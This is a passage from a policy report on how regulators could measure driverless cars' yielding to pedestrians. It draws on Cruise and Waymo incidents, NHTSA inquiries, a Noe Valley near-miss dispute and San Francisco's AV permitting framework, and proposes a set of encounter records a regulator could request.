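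Friedlander had also shown city supervisors a video of a Cruise car accelerating toward two women and two children in a crosswalk, braking briefly, and then swerving around them. That looks like a clear failure to yield under the scoring rule. The video is good evidence that the incident happened, but it can't show how often the car did this.

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN review of hundreds of incidents, including alleged failures to yield to pedestrians. Waymo replied, correctly, that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. But that fraction is a poor measure of how often its cars yield, because a ride may include many yielding opportunities or none, and most people who wait for a car to pass never report it. Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near misses to regulators, but the bill failed.

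Federal investigators can demand records that outsiders never see. In October 2023, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. That same month, a Cruise car dragged a woman after another driver knocked her into its path. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Regulators that rely on a company's footage therefore need the complete recording.

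After other vehicles rear-ended Cruise's cars, NHTSA also investigated the cars for braking too hard. It closed the investigation in August 2024, following a software recall. A fleet that takes too little care in some encounters can evidently also brake too hard in others.

Federal investigations, such as the NTSB's inquiry into a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, can establish in detail why a car failed to stop. But investigators choose cases because something went wrong, so even many such cases would not show how often cars yield.

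### The Noe Valley dispute

*Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Ben Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco on 28 August 2026 when his two-year-old daughter fell in the crosswalk. Fisher says a Waymo car that had been waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection just as she stumbled. He rushed forward with the stroller to block the car, and it stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. Waymo says the car's sensors had detected the pedestrians and that it had already stopped before Fisher pushed the stroller in front of it.

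The car had a stop sign, so the encounter shouldn't count toward a yielding rate for uncontrolled crossings. It still helps show what a record would need to contain, because the two accounts differ only on the order of events over a few seconds.

The 4-metre distance is consistent with both accounts. A car that has just pulled away might be travelling at 5 miles an hour and, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and firm but comfortable braking, could stop in about 1.5 metres. If the software was already braking for the child, 4 metres was a comfortable margin. If it hadn't detected her, the car would have covered that distance in less than two seconds.

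Time-stamped positions for the car, the child and the stroller would settle the order:

| Order of events | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The car stops, then the stroller enters its path | Waymo's account is correct |
| The car starts braking, the stroller enters its path, then the car stops | The car was already responding, but Fisher had little time to see that |
| The stroller enters the car's path, then the car starts braking | Fisher may have prevented a collision |

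In the third case, the car might still have braked for the child a moment later. The speed the software was planning might show whether it would have, but positions can't.

The same data would also show whether the car should have left the stop sign, which matters more for yielding. If the girl was in the car's lane or still walking toward it when the car set off, the car probably failed to yield, regardless of where it stopped. The driver in *People v. Hahn* lost on similar facts. If she had already cleared the lane and then fallen outside the car's path, setting off was reasonable.

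California's rules don't guarantee that such a record survives. The DMV requires the car's data recorder to store at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years, but this incident involved no collision. A notice of noncompliance would have let the DMV ask for the data, but police can issue one only for a violation an officer observes. The family, and apparently a passenger in the car, had to report the incident themselves.

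### San Francisco's permitting framework

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (September 2025) proposes five stages, from testing with a safety driver to commercial service across the whole city at all hours. To advance, a company would have to drive enough miles while staying within set limits for crashes, injuries, deaths, blocked emergency vehicles, long unplanned stops and cars that someone has to retrieve.

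The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) main complaint is that cities can't check any of this. Federal crash reporting doesn't require companies to publish their mileage, and the public version omits detailed locations. Since January 2025, California's utilities commission, which licenses the taxi services, has required reports on mileage, crashes, complaints, citations and stoppages. But companies asked for confidential treatment, and the first reports were heavily redacted. Some earlier confidentiality claims had been "under review" for more than three years. Because the real data were inadequate, SFCTA had to demonstrate its framework with simulated data for an imaginary company.

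The framework lists failure to yield to pedestrians among the problems reported in San Francisco, but none of its measures or report templates covers yielding. A company whose vehicles never yielded to people waiting at the kerb could still pass all five stages, as long as nobody got hurt.

That is a missed opportunity, because yielding data would accumulate much faster than crash data. In SFCTA's simulation, the company had its first minor crash within 309,000 driverless miles, which put its rate at 324 per 100 million miles. The limit was 132, so SFCTA placed the company on provisional status. The rate later fell below the limit because the company drove more miles without another crash. If the vehicles had one opportunity to yield every ten miles, those 309,000 miles would have included about 31,000 opportunities, enough to compare many individual crossings.

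### The data a regulator would need

No independent yielding rate for a driverless fleet appears to exist, in the United States, China or anywhere else. The nearest thing is still Fowler's test at one crosswalk. A regulator could change that by requesting a fairly small set of records:

1. Every encounter at a sample of uncontrolled crossings, which the regulator chooses after the period ends. An encounter should enter the file whenever someone is on the crossing or within five feet of the kerb as the car approaches, even if that person never crosses.
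2. The positions of the car and the pedestrian ten times a second on a single clock, with the car's speed and braking. The record should start ten seconds before the car would reach the crossing, and end when the car has passed or the pedestrian is clear.
3. The positions of nearby vehicles, to identify cars that were alone.
4. The software version, and whether the automated system, a person in the car or a remote driver was in control.
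5. Camera footage from a random sample of passes, including some in which the log shows no pedestrian, to check for people the software missed.

The regulator should ask for position data instead of an already calculated yielding rate, so that it can apply its own scoring rule and fill in the report form for each software version.

The request needn't cover every encounter in the state. If a fleet yields 65 percent of the time, a sample of 2,000 opportunities to yield would estimate that rate to within about three percentage points, even with a design effect of 1.95. The company would have to supply more than 2,000 encounters, because many would involve bystanders or cars too close to stop and wouldn't count as opportunities to yield.

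Most of these records should be practical to produce, because the DMV can already ask for a car's speed, braking and distance data after a notice. The regulator would now receive data on ordinary encounters as well as alleged violations. The DMV's power to ask about violations and risky driving may not extend to this routine data, so California might need a new reporting rule. Positions and times don't include faces or number plates, and SFCTA designed its own templates so that the city could publish them in full, but the camera footage would need more protection.

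The regulator would have to collect the human baseline itself by filming some of the same crossings during the same weeks. It could also use the footage to check the company's logs.
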